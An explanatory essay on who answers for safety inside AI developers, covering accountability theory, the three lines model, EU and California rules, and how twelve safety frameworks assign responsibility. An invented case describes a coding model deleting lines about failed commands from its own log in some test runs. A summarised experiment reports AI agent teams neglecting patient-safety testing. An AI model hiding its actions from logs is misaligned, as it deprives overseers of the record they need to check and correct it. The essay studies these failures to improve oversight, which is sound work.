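# Who is accountable for safety inside AI companies

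## What accountability for safety means inside an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and faults, and decide when other people may use them. Much of this happens before any customer or regulator has seen the model, so a good deal depends on how each company divides safety work among its staff. Job descriptions, published policies, committees and boards set out part of that division. Staff settle the rest by habit and judgement, for example when a test result looks strange and no policy covers it. Accountability for safety concerns who is responsible for managing a given danger, who can halt work because of it, and who has to answer for it afterwards. Most of the vocabulary for discussing accountability comes from older research on public administration and industrial accidents.

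### Responsibility and accountability

A responsibility here means a task or risk that colleagues expect a particular person or team to look after. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) calls this role responsibility and separates it from other senses of the word. An engineer whose faulty filter let a harmful answer through is causally responsible for it. The company may be legally responsible and have to pay. Anyone who deserves blame is morally responsible. Role responsibility belongs to whoever had the job of checking the filter, regardless of who is responsible in the other senses, and a company can assign that job before anything goes wrong. Drawing on earlier work, the paper also lists ways in which role responsibility fails: nobody assigns the task, two parties both hold it, or the holder is never told about it.

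Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever hears the account, which might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences might be a fine, a disciplinary measure, a ruined reputation or a veto on the actor's decision. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is just handing over information.

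A developer that publishes its test results is being transparent, but Bovens would not call that accountability if no particular body can question the results and act on the answers. He also excluded consultation before a decision, since an account comes after the fact. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, describes a process in three phases (the actor informs, the forum deliberates, and consequences follow), but many arrangements stop after the first.

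Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so his scheme needs care when applied to a company. In a company, the forum is usually the actor's own manager. Bovens noted that middle managers in any hierarchy are both actor and forum. A head of safety, for example, hears the evaluators' account and then gives her own to the chief executive. Unlike a court or an audit office, each of these listeners may also have a launch date to meet.

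Bovens also discussed what political theorists call the problem of many hands. When a decision has passed through several people and committees, outsiders can hardly tell who contributed what. They can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens thought the last option was morally the most adequate, but it is also the most demanding because it requires a record of who did what. Holding the whole company to account is easier for an outsider, but it doesn't settle who inside the company is accountable.

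### Written controls and the chain of decision

Control-based accountability works through written documents. The company writes down roles, the test results at which it will act (thresholds), and the approvals a release needs. Reporting lines, the chains of managers each team answers to, determine who hears the team's account of its conduct. Audits check whether people did what the documents require, and sanctions follow if they did not. Many firms arrange these jobs by the three lines model, which separates the people who take risks, the people who challenge them, and the people who audit both. Under Bovens's distinction, an order or a bonus is control without accountability, because it steers conduct but doesn't require anyone to explain anything.

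OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Version 2 covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development as well. A model reaches High in the first area if, for example, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The thresholds deliberately leave out many other worrying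 risks, such as persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies, according to its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

In a large developer, the chain usually starts with an evaluator, who runs the tests. A safety team interprets the results and proposes safeguards. An internal committee then reviews the evidence and advises the chief executive, who decides under the oversight of a board committee. The names and some of the steps vary between companies. At OpenAI, the internal committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions. It recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. Under this arrangement, the leadership holds stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, a test or a release, and is several steps removed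 from the evaluator who ran the tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI writes there that its determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group for review, but does not specify which ones must.

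### Sensemaking

Staff do not take every oddity to a committee, and they first have to decide that something is odd. Karl Weick (1936–2026), an organisational theorist at the University of Michigan, called this sensemaking, the informal process by which colleagues settle what an unclear signal means, how serious it is and who should act. In his account, people pick a few cues out of a stream of events, put them into words, and agree on a story plausible enough to act on. Their actions then affect what they see next. Weick (2020) traced this vocabulary to his book *The Social Psychology of Organizing*, first published in 1969.

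The story only has to be plausible, but Sally Maitlis of the University of Oxford, quoted by Daniel Butcher in *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, says the first plausible story is comforting and can make leaders less open to evidence against it. Her example is the early weeks of Covid-19, when governments' view of the virus as flu-like or airborne shaped what they looked for afterwards. She also reports Weick's observation that people notice what they have the concepts, roles and capabilities to act on. If that is right, a company's written categories affect even informal conversations, because staff who have no procedure for a signal may not notice it.

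*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) cites a distinction from research on software projects between formal control, over behaviour and outcomes, and informal control, which comes from the peer group or from a person's own standards. An evaluator is under informal control if she reads every transcript because her colleagues would think less of her otherwise. Finding out whether practitioners get enough time together to interpret results takes interview research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a synthesis of empirical studies, recommends that companies provide opportunities for shared sensemaking across job functions.

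### An invented example: three runs in two hundred

The following case is invented. Five days before a launch, an evaluator is testing a new coding model. She has it repair the same broken program 200 times inside a closed test environment. It repairs the program every time, but in 3 of the runs it also deletes lines from the log that records its commands. The deletions cause no damage, and those runs look normal to anyone who doesn't read the log.

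Three in 200 is 1.5 percent, but with so few cases the true rate is uncertain. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. If the behaviour carried over to real use, even the bottom of that range would be about 3,000 such runs per million.

She starts with the written procedure. The company's framework sets thresholds for biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and deleting log lines crosses none of them. Real frameworks can have similar gaps. In 2025 OpenAI listed "Undermining Safeguards" as one of its research categories, which are areas it studies without setting a threshold. The listed response was to make a stronger case that the safeguards would hold, but this applied only to models that had already reached High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas.

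She files the finding anyway, and the form has a field for an owner. The capability team tests what models can do, and this finding is about what the model tends to do. The security team runs the logging system, which kept a second copy, so from its side nothing failed. The product team handles user complaints, and there are no users yet. Each answer is defensible. The field stays blank, or two teams each believe the other has filled it in. By Monday the finding is one line in an appendix, "logging anomaly, 1.5 percent, under review". By custom, the internal committee discusses only anomalies above 2 percent and treats the rest as noise. The committee recommends the launch, the chief executive approves it, and the board committee receives a summary without the line, even though everyone has followed the procedure.

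On the same Thursday the evaluator posts the three transcripts in a team channel. A colleague remembers that a similar oddity last spring turned out to be a fault in the test software. He repeats the task 50 times and reports that he saw nothing, and people conclude that the behaviour was noise. Nobody calculates that if the true rate is 1.5 percent, 50 runs in a row will be clean 47 percent of the time (0.985 to the power of 50). He would need about 200 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour even once. The missing threshold matters here too, because people in the channel are used to raising a "bio problem" or a "cyber problem" and this is neither. Eleven of them have read the message, and most assume that the head of safety is dealing with it. The head of safety has read it too, and assumes that the evaluator would have come to her if it were serious.

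Suppose instead that a security engineer reads the transcripts over the weekend, notices that all three deletions cover failed commands, and calls the committee chair, who gets the launch delayed by two days. The written procedure would not have led to that call, but the call would have achieved little if the chair had no recognised way to ask for a delay.

Sending every unexplained result to the committee would probably not solve the problem. A large test programme produces dozens of oddities, most of them faults in the tests, and a committee that receives them all will soon stop reading them. Somebody has to choose in advance which kinds of behaviour must be escalated, however rare they are, and name the person who then decides what to do.

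### Matching accountability with control

In the invented company, the evaluator would have to explain herself if the log deletions later caused harm, though she could not have stopped the launch. The launch manager could have stopped it but is accountable only for the launch date. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Grote, Parker and Crowston in the *Academy of Management Review*, offers a theory of why such arrangements are dangerous. It defines control as understanding what is happening and being able to influence it with predictable results. Control enables people to prevent bad outcomes, and accountability motivates them to do so. The paper's first proposition is that risks fall to the extent that the same people have both.

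Accountability and control can be misaligned in two ways, both seen in the example. Someone who is accountable but has no control has a reason to prevent harm but can't do so. Someone who has control but isn't accountable may act only out of self-interest, even when they could prevent harm. The person in control can also create both problems by passing accountability to someone without control, as the launch manager would by asking the evaluator to sign a statement that testing is complete.

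An easy way to satisfy this principle is to hold each person accountable only for the little that he or she controls. With AI models, that could leave much that no one answers for, since even the developers cannot fully predict what a complex model will do. Grote and colleagues argue that if senior managers push staff to the edge of what they can control in order to gain a competitive advantage, those managers must answer for how the system works and what results from it. They expect this to lead managers to set up sound procedures for reducing risk and strong ties to independent oversight bodies.

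This theory's propositions still need testing, and much of it concerns the split between the companies that build AI and those that use it. Applying it to an evaluator and a launch manager in one firm extends it, though in a natural way. Some of the research that Grote and colleagues cite does concern individuals. In that research, accountability reduced biases in people's decisions only where they understood the biases, and job autonomy eased the stress of being held accountable. So making the evaluator more accountable without giving her more time, information or authority would probably make her more anxious and the launch no safer.

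### What accident research adds

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. Much of the thinking about it comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which keep strong safety records even though some of their equipment is unreliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises what such organisations do. They treat small irregularities as conditions that need attention, so three odd runs would need an explanation before anyone could dismiss them as noise. They value maintenance as well as novelty. They spread responsibility for safety widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly. When something fails, they look for ways to improve the system before they look for a culprit.

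The "no blame" habit is more compatible than it seems with Bovens's view that accountability requires possible consequences. He counts rewards and vetoes as consequences, and a company can protect the person who reports a fault while still questioning the manager who ignored the report. The company has to make that difference clear, or staff will assume they'll be punished for reporting faults and keep quiet.

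The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 after rubber seals in its booster rockets failed in cold weather. In a 1996 study of how an organisation full of competent engineers can stop seeing a danger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded condition as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for. As Kroll and colleagues retell it, pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from determining the decision. People could come to accept the log deletions in the same way. If the model ships and nothing bad happens, the next evaluator who sees 5 in 200 will be told that the last version did it too.

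Written controls can also drift. Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that correctly showed a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department then changed assumptions in the risk model in response. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn against treating safety culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. Habits grow out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power, and the same incentives and haste that cause accidents also erode good habits. Appointing an official critic may achieve very little. In experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues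 argue largely by analogy from other industries and do not measure how common these conditions are at AI developers, but their argument fits the invented case well, where the evaluator was free to speak and did so twice.

They think the organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. The invented company would have to decide, before setting any launch date, that it won't release a model that tampers with its own log until a named person can explain why the model did so.

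## The three lines model and the laws that require named responsibility

Large companies in banking, aviation and other industries already use a standard method, the three lines model, to decide who answers for which risk. Nobody is sure where it came from. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggested something similar in 1999, and a British regulator's report mentioned it by name in 2003. Other regulators began to recommend it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which poor risk management helped cause. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75 percent of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it.

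Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, collected this history in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and worked out how an AI developer could adopt the model. Judging from public documents, neither the big technology companies nor smaller labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the model at the time, although the big companies did have internal auditors.

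### Who sits in each line

The people who build the models make up the first line. In a research lab, the lead of each project manages that project's risks. A manager for a whole research area may be above the project leads, and the executive in charge of research or product development is at the top. These managers look for risks, estimate them and reduce them, for example by retraining a model on selected data or restricting who can use it. They also have to make sure the product complies with the law and tell the board how much risk remains. Schuett advises against splitting the top position between two executives, because that can dilute responsibility.

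The second line consists mainly of risk managers and lawyers. They write policies, train researchers and supply expertise the builders lack. They also monitor how well the builders manage risk, and challenge them when they do it badly. A chief risk officer is the one person accountable for the risk management process, and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line work to their technical safety or ethics teams, since such teams rarely see risk management as their job.

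Internal auditors form the third line. They judge whether the builders and risk staff are doing their work properly, and they report to the board, usually to its audit committee. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, so they need an ally inside the company who does not answer to those executives. In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett explains that the chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate.

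Under this scheme, the risk staff can object and the auditors can report, but the executives decide whether to launch. The board can overrule the executives or replace the chief executive. People's duties, rather than their job titles, determine which group they belong to. A lawyer responsible for making a product comply with the law counts as one of the builders, while a lawyer who only writes legal opinions belongs with the risk staff.

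### The invented launch under the three lines model

In the invented launch, a coding model deleted lines from its own log in 3 of 200 test runs, and nobody was responsible for the finding. Under Schuett's scheme, the research lead for the coding model would be responsible by default, because he is responsible for that model's risks. The capability, security and product teams could still correctly say that the finding isn't theirs. If the research lead disputed his responsibility, the question would go to the head of research, who couldn't pass it to anyone else.

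The chief risk officer's staff would then have a reason to question the explanation. Someone with statistical training would see that the colleague's 50 clean runs proved little, and would ask where the committee's custom of ignoring anomalies below 2 percent came from. The officer could also report the finding to the board's risk committee without going through the launch manager.

All this depends on the risk staff seeing the transcripts. Schuett cites research by Zhivitskaya (2015), who found that risk staff might not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them. If the chief risk officer receives only the one-line entry in the appendix, she has almost nothing to challenge. It is also unclear whom the evaluator should report to. If she reports to the head of research, her manager has a launch date to meet. Reporting to the chief risk officer would make her more independent,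 but she would work further from the people who could explain what the model did.

The internal auditors would probably not have examined this finding before the launch. They might instead take forty old anomaly reports and count how many had a named owner, or ask who had approved the 2 percent custom. Doing this a year earlier could have prevented the problem. Schuett acknowledges that people in other industries often see internal audit as intervening too late.

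### The case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" only for a team that evaluates the company's risk management, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. A safety team that tests its own company's model does not meet this definition. Schuett wrote that, based on public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team at the time.

He mainly argues that risk management can look sound on paper and fail in practice, and that some failures will stay hidden unless finding them is somebody's job. He uses model evaluations as an example. A developer may not test for some capability, and results from the lab may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the ones building it, and they have strong reasons to play down a worrying result. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, so they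 would become unreliable if models learned to deceive their testers. An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret them.

Schuett applies the same reasoning to safety frameworks. When he wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company was complying only superficially. They could also be a trusted contact for employees who want to report misconduct.

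Schuett concedes that internal auditors slow things down. Researchers and executives may find them annoying, and some will resist them for fear they will expose flaws. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company.

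He also worries about capture, because senior managers can informally influence auditors who are independent on the organisation chart. He therefore wants external auditors alongside the internal ones. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing, auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and at the time there was no established method for auditing frontier AI developers.

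The shortage of skill matters more for some audits than for others. In his 2022 paper, Schuett separates compliance audits, which check conduct against rules, from open-ended risk audits, which look for dangers that the rules have missed. An auditor with ordinary training can find out whether a committee met before a launch, but judging whether a test for deception works takes knowledge that even the developers only partly have. A compliance audit would have done little for the invented company, because everyone there had followed the procedure. It needed a risk audit, which few people can do well.

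### Criticism of the model, and the missing evidence

Most of the criticism comes from banking. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), whose objections Schuett summarises, argue that companies have often rewarded risk-takers for making profits rather than for being cautious. They also argue that risk staff work so closely with the risk-takers that they can adopt their attitudes, and often know too little to challenge them. Other critics complain of bureaucracy, or say that the model creates a false sense of security. As Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The eleven people who read the evaluator's message in the team channel had this problem, and adding a risk department and an audit team could reproduce it.

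The lines can also overlap. Risk staff are supposed to help the builders as well as challenge them, and a risk manager who helped design a safeguard is badly placed to find fault with it later. Grote and colleagues also theorise that risks fall when the same people have both accountability and control. The head of research has both, whereas the chief risk officer answers for the risk management process but can't stop a launch. Giving her a veto would correct that, but it would also make her a party to every launch decision she is supposed to criticise.

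Schuett does not think these objections defeat the model, and argues that a company needs both a clear structure and capable people who are willing to use it. But he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is slightly better. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the survey was small and measured only perceptions, and other studies he cites concern fraud and financial controls, where auditors know much better what they are looking for. He treats past corporate scandals as weak evidence against the model and its continued popularity as weak evidence for it.

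### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Schuett says evidence is lacking partly because nobody can run randomised trials on the structure of companies. Researchers can run them on teams of AI agents, which are language models that write and run code and send messages with little human direction. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders. They also varied how the team handled safety. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the tests with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

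In one job, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for at most 14. The agents had to decide how much of each goal to give up, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

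Teams did worse than single agents, by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but by only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Transcripts suggest that the Mythos Preview teams did worse because their agents were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the fault if they did discover it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

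The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, then shared it with every coder. Across the five models, the safety lead raised the sepsis score by 26 points over that of an ordinary team, the document raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32.

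The ranking changed in a second job, which was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. There the lead added 1.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the document added about 5 and the two together added 8.5. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With the one model for which the researchers report this comparison in detail, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the team's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

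The lead and the document seem to have worked in different ways. In the sepsis job, the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute 76 percent of the lead's benefit, but 6 percent of the document's, to more testing, discovery of harm and attempts to fix it. They infer that the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. They warn that this breakdown is not causal, because they observed those behaviours and did not assign them. The same analysis explained much less in the news job.

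Some of the remedies that failed are more relevant to the three lines model. In the sepsis job, having agents review each coder's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, and should fix any problem wherever it came from, did not close it either. The designated lead was the only agent given a similar instruction. This fits the complaint that putting several people in charge leaves nobody in charge.

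Even so, the experiment is only suggestive about human organisations. The agents had no salary, career or launch bonus, so management could not co-opt them in the usual ways. A human safety officer has to weigh her instructions against the chief executive's opinion of her. The lead could also rewrite anyone's code, which is more power than a chief risk officer has in Schuett's scheme. The researchers tested only Claude models, on jobs designed to make safety and business goals conflict. In the sepsis job, the benefit of a lead varied so much between models, from 79 points with Mythos Preview to none with Opus 4.1, that the result is a poor guide to how people will behave.

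### What the European Union asks of a developer's organisation

The most detailed official text on a developer's internal organisation is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the Act's duties for such models would fall on about 5 to 15 companies, according to their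 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

Commitment 8 of the chapter concerns responsibility for "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale danger that comes from the most capable models. It divides the work much as the three lines model does:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run research or product development. They manage the risks and the response to serious incidents, and assign narrower duties to the managers below them.
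- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. A larger company that does all four things, to a degree appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the Code. It can organise itself differently, but without that presumption. When Schuett made his case for internal audit, the AI Act had no rule on the subject, and he noted that the Code might add one. The Code comes close to doing so, because the presumption requires an internal audit function "or equivalent", although the general text mentions internal auditors only "if available".

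Keeping the monitoring executive out of research and product development answers the criticism that risk staff sit too close to the people they watch. But Commitment 8 doesn't give that executive the authority to stop a launch. In the invented company, the head of research would be responsible for dealing with the log deletions, and the chief risk officer could object to his explanation, but the chief executive could still approve the launch. The Code does require a company to reduce any systemic risk it has judged unacceptable and then assess the risk again. Much therefore depends on who makes that judgement and whether that person is told about three odd runs in 200.

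The European Commission's text also requires the board to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This is useful because an executive who can't get the transcripts, or enough computing time to repeat a test 200 times, can't do the monitoring they are responsible for.

Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, open challenge to decisions, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are easy to run, but it is much harder to show that an objection has ever changed a launch. A company could do well on several of these indicators and still ignore its evaluator. Researchers who study organisations use the term "decoupling" for this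 gap between an organisation's announced formal structures and what its staff do.

The record-keeping provisions may matter more for accountability after the fact. A signatory has to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessments and be ready to show them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It normally has to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties make the AI Office a forum in Bovens's sense. An incident report must include the chain of events, the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, but it does not have to identify who in the company decided what, which leaves the problem of many hands unsolved.

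### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a lighter approach. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the law, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen says the framework must cover internal governance controls, among other things, and the developer must review it every year. SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report dangers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes.

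The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This closes a gap, because staff may use a powerful model long before its public release. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so journalists and outside researchers cannot question them.

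The EU Code describes what a developer's governance should look like, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves the design to the developer and holds it to what it has published. SB 53 therefore gives companies some reason to write vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate leadership review" is harder to break than a promise that the head of research will personally sign off every unexplained test result. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is probably small compared with the cost of delaying a major launch.

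New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of the three lines model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable.

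| Instrument | Duty concerning internal organisation | Who is bound | Sanction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance; provide resources; promote a healthy risk culture | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Commission action under the AI Act, such as demands for information or a model recall | AI Act rules from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
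| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | January 1, 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Six companies that signed | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. California's law is only a few months older than these enforcement powers. Regulators and courts have therefore had little time to settle what counts as an "appropriate" division of responsibility, or how specific a published description of governance has to be.

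## How twelve companies' safety frameworks assign responsibility

California's SB 53 holds a developer to the safety framework it publishes, and signatories of the European Code must give theirs to the AI Office. The wording of these documents therefore matters more than it did when they were purely voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of them to establish what each company has committed to, including who decides, who may object and who checks.

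The twelve companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 international meeting where companies promised to do so. Six other companies that made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one when the researchers finished their work.

### How the researchers scored the documents

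Working at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, the researchers derived 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings, which were identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. The possible scores for each criterion were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. A company scored 0 if its framework did not mention the practice and 10 if it only mentioned it. Writing "we may" earned a company a lower score than writing "we will". One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others then reviewed every score for consistency.

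Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores were unsurprising because the researchers held a young industry to standards that other industries had taken decades to develop. On governance, where the median was 20 percent, Anthropic led with 49 percent, followed by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, with 38 percent and OpenAI with 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a caveat to G42's ranking.

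The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing text on every criterion. It would score 75 percent for governance, far above the median, but only 39 percent for risk analysis. They suggest that the governance gap may exist because companies haven't adopted known practices, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, roles an AI company could copy. Nobody has comparable experience in measuring the risk of a model with new abilities. The researchers also suggest that companies whose models are not at the frontier might find it easier to make ambitious promises because they may face less pressure to carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

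### Who owns a risk, and who can object

Companies wrote most clearly about how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for this procedure. They were much vaguer about who is responsible for particular risks. Only Microsoft did well, scoring 75 percent for delegating authority to designated senior executives, while seven companies scored 10 percent or less. An evaluator who found a risk at one of those seven could look up the steps for approving a release and still not know who should deal with it.

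G42 was the only company to describe a proper management committee for risk. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Nine companies scored zero on the criterion for such a committee, including OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group only advises. OpenAI scored 90 percent on a separate criterion for advisory committees.

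The criterion for an executive risk officer follows the three lines model. Eight companies scored zero on it. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers could not tell whether that person is meant to make decisions or challenge them. No company scored above 50 percent for having people who can challenge management. NVIDIA scored 50 percent partly for interviewing engineering teams about a model's abilities and possible threats. These interviews gather dissent but do not give anyone the power to act on it.

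Schuett had found no sign of internal audit teams at frontier developers. Stelling and colleagues found little change in the published documents, with seven companies scoring zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because its framework falls under the company's general system of independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would judge a model's risks or only confirm that staff had followed the procedure. Outside audits have the same limit. G42 promises one every year to verify compliance, and Anthropic promises a review about once a year that covers procedure and expressly excludes substance, so the invented company could have passed either review.

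Two companies described strong oversight by the board. OpenAI's directors may reverse a decision by management, and at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Both scored 90 percent for board oversight, while nine of the other ten scored 10 percent or less. But Naver's total for governance was only 18 percent because it had written so little about owners, auditors or reporting channels. Without these, matters that need the board's decision may never reach it.

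### Risk culture and freedom to speak up

Stelling and colleagues assessed culture on three criteria: the tone that leaders set, the company's risk culture, and its speak-up culture, meaning how safely staff can report problems. On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent. It commits to making attention to risk part of the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, asking engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 percent for regular, compulsory information security training. xAI also scored 50 percent, for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

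These are weak grounds for a score of 50. Security training teaches staff to protect the model from theft, but not how to interpret an odd test result. xAI had said only that it might ask questions. The criterion can probably do little more than separate companies that wrote something about culture from those that wrote nothing.

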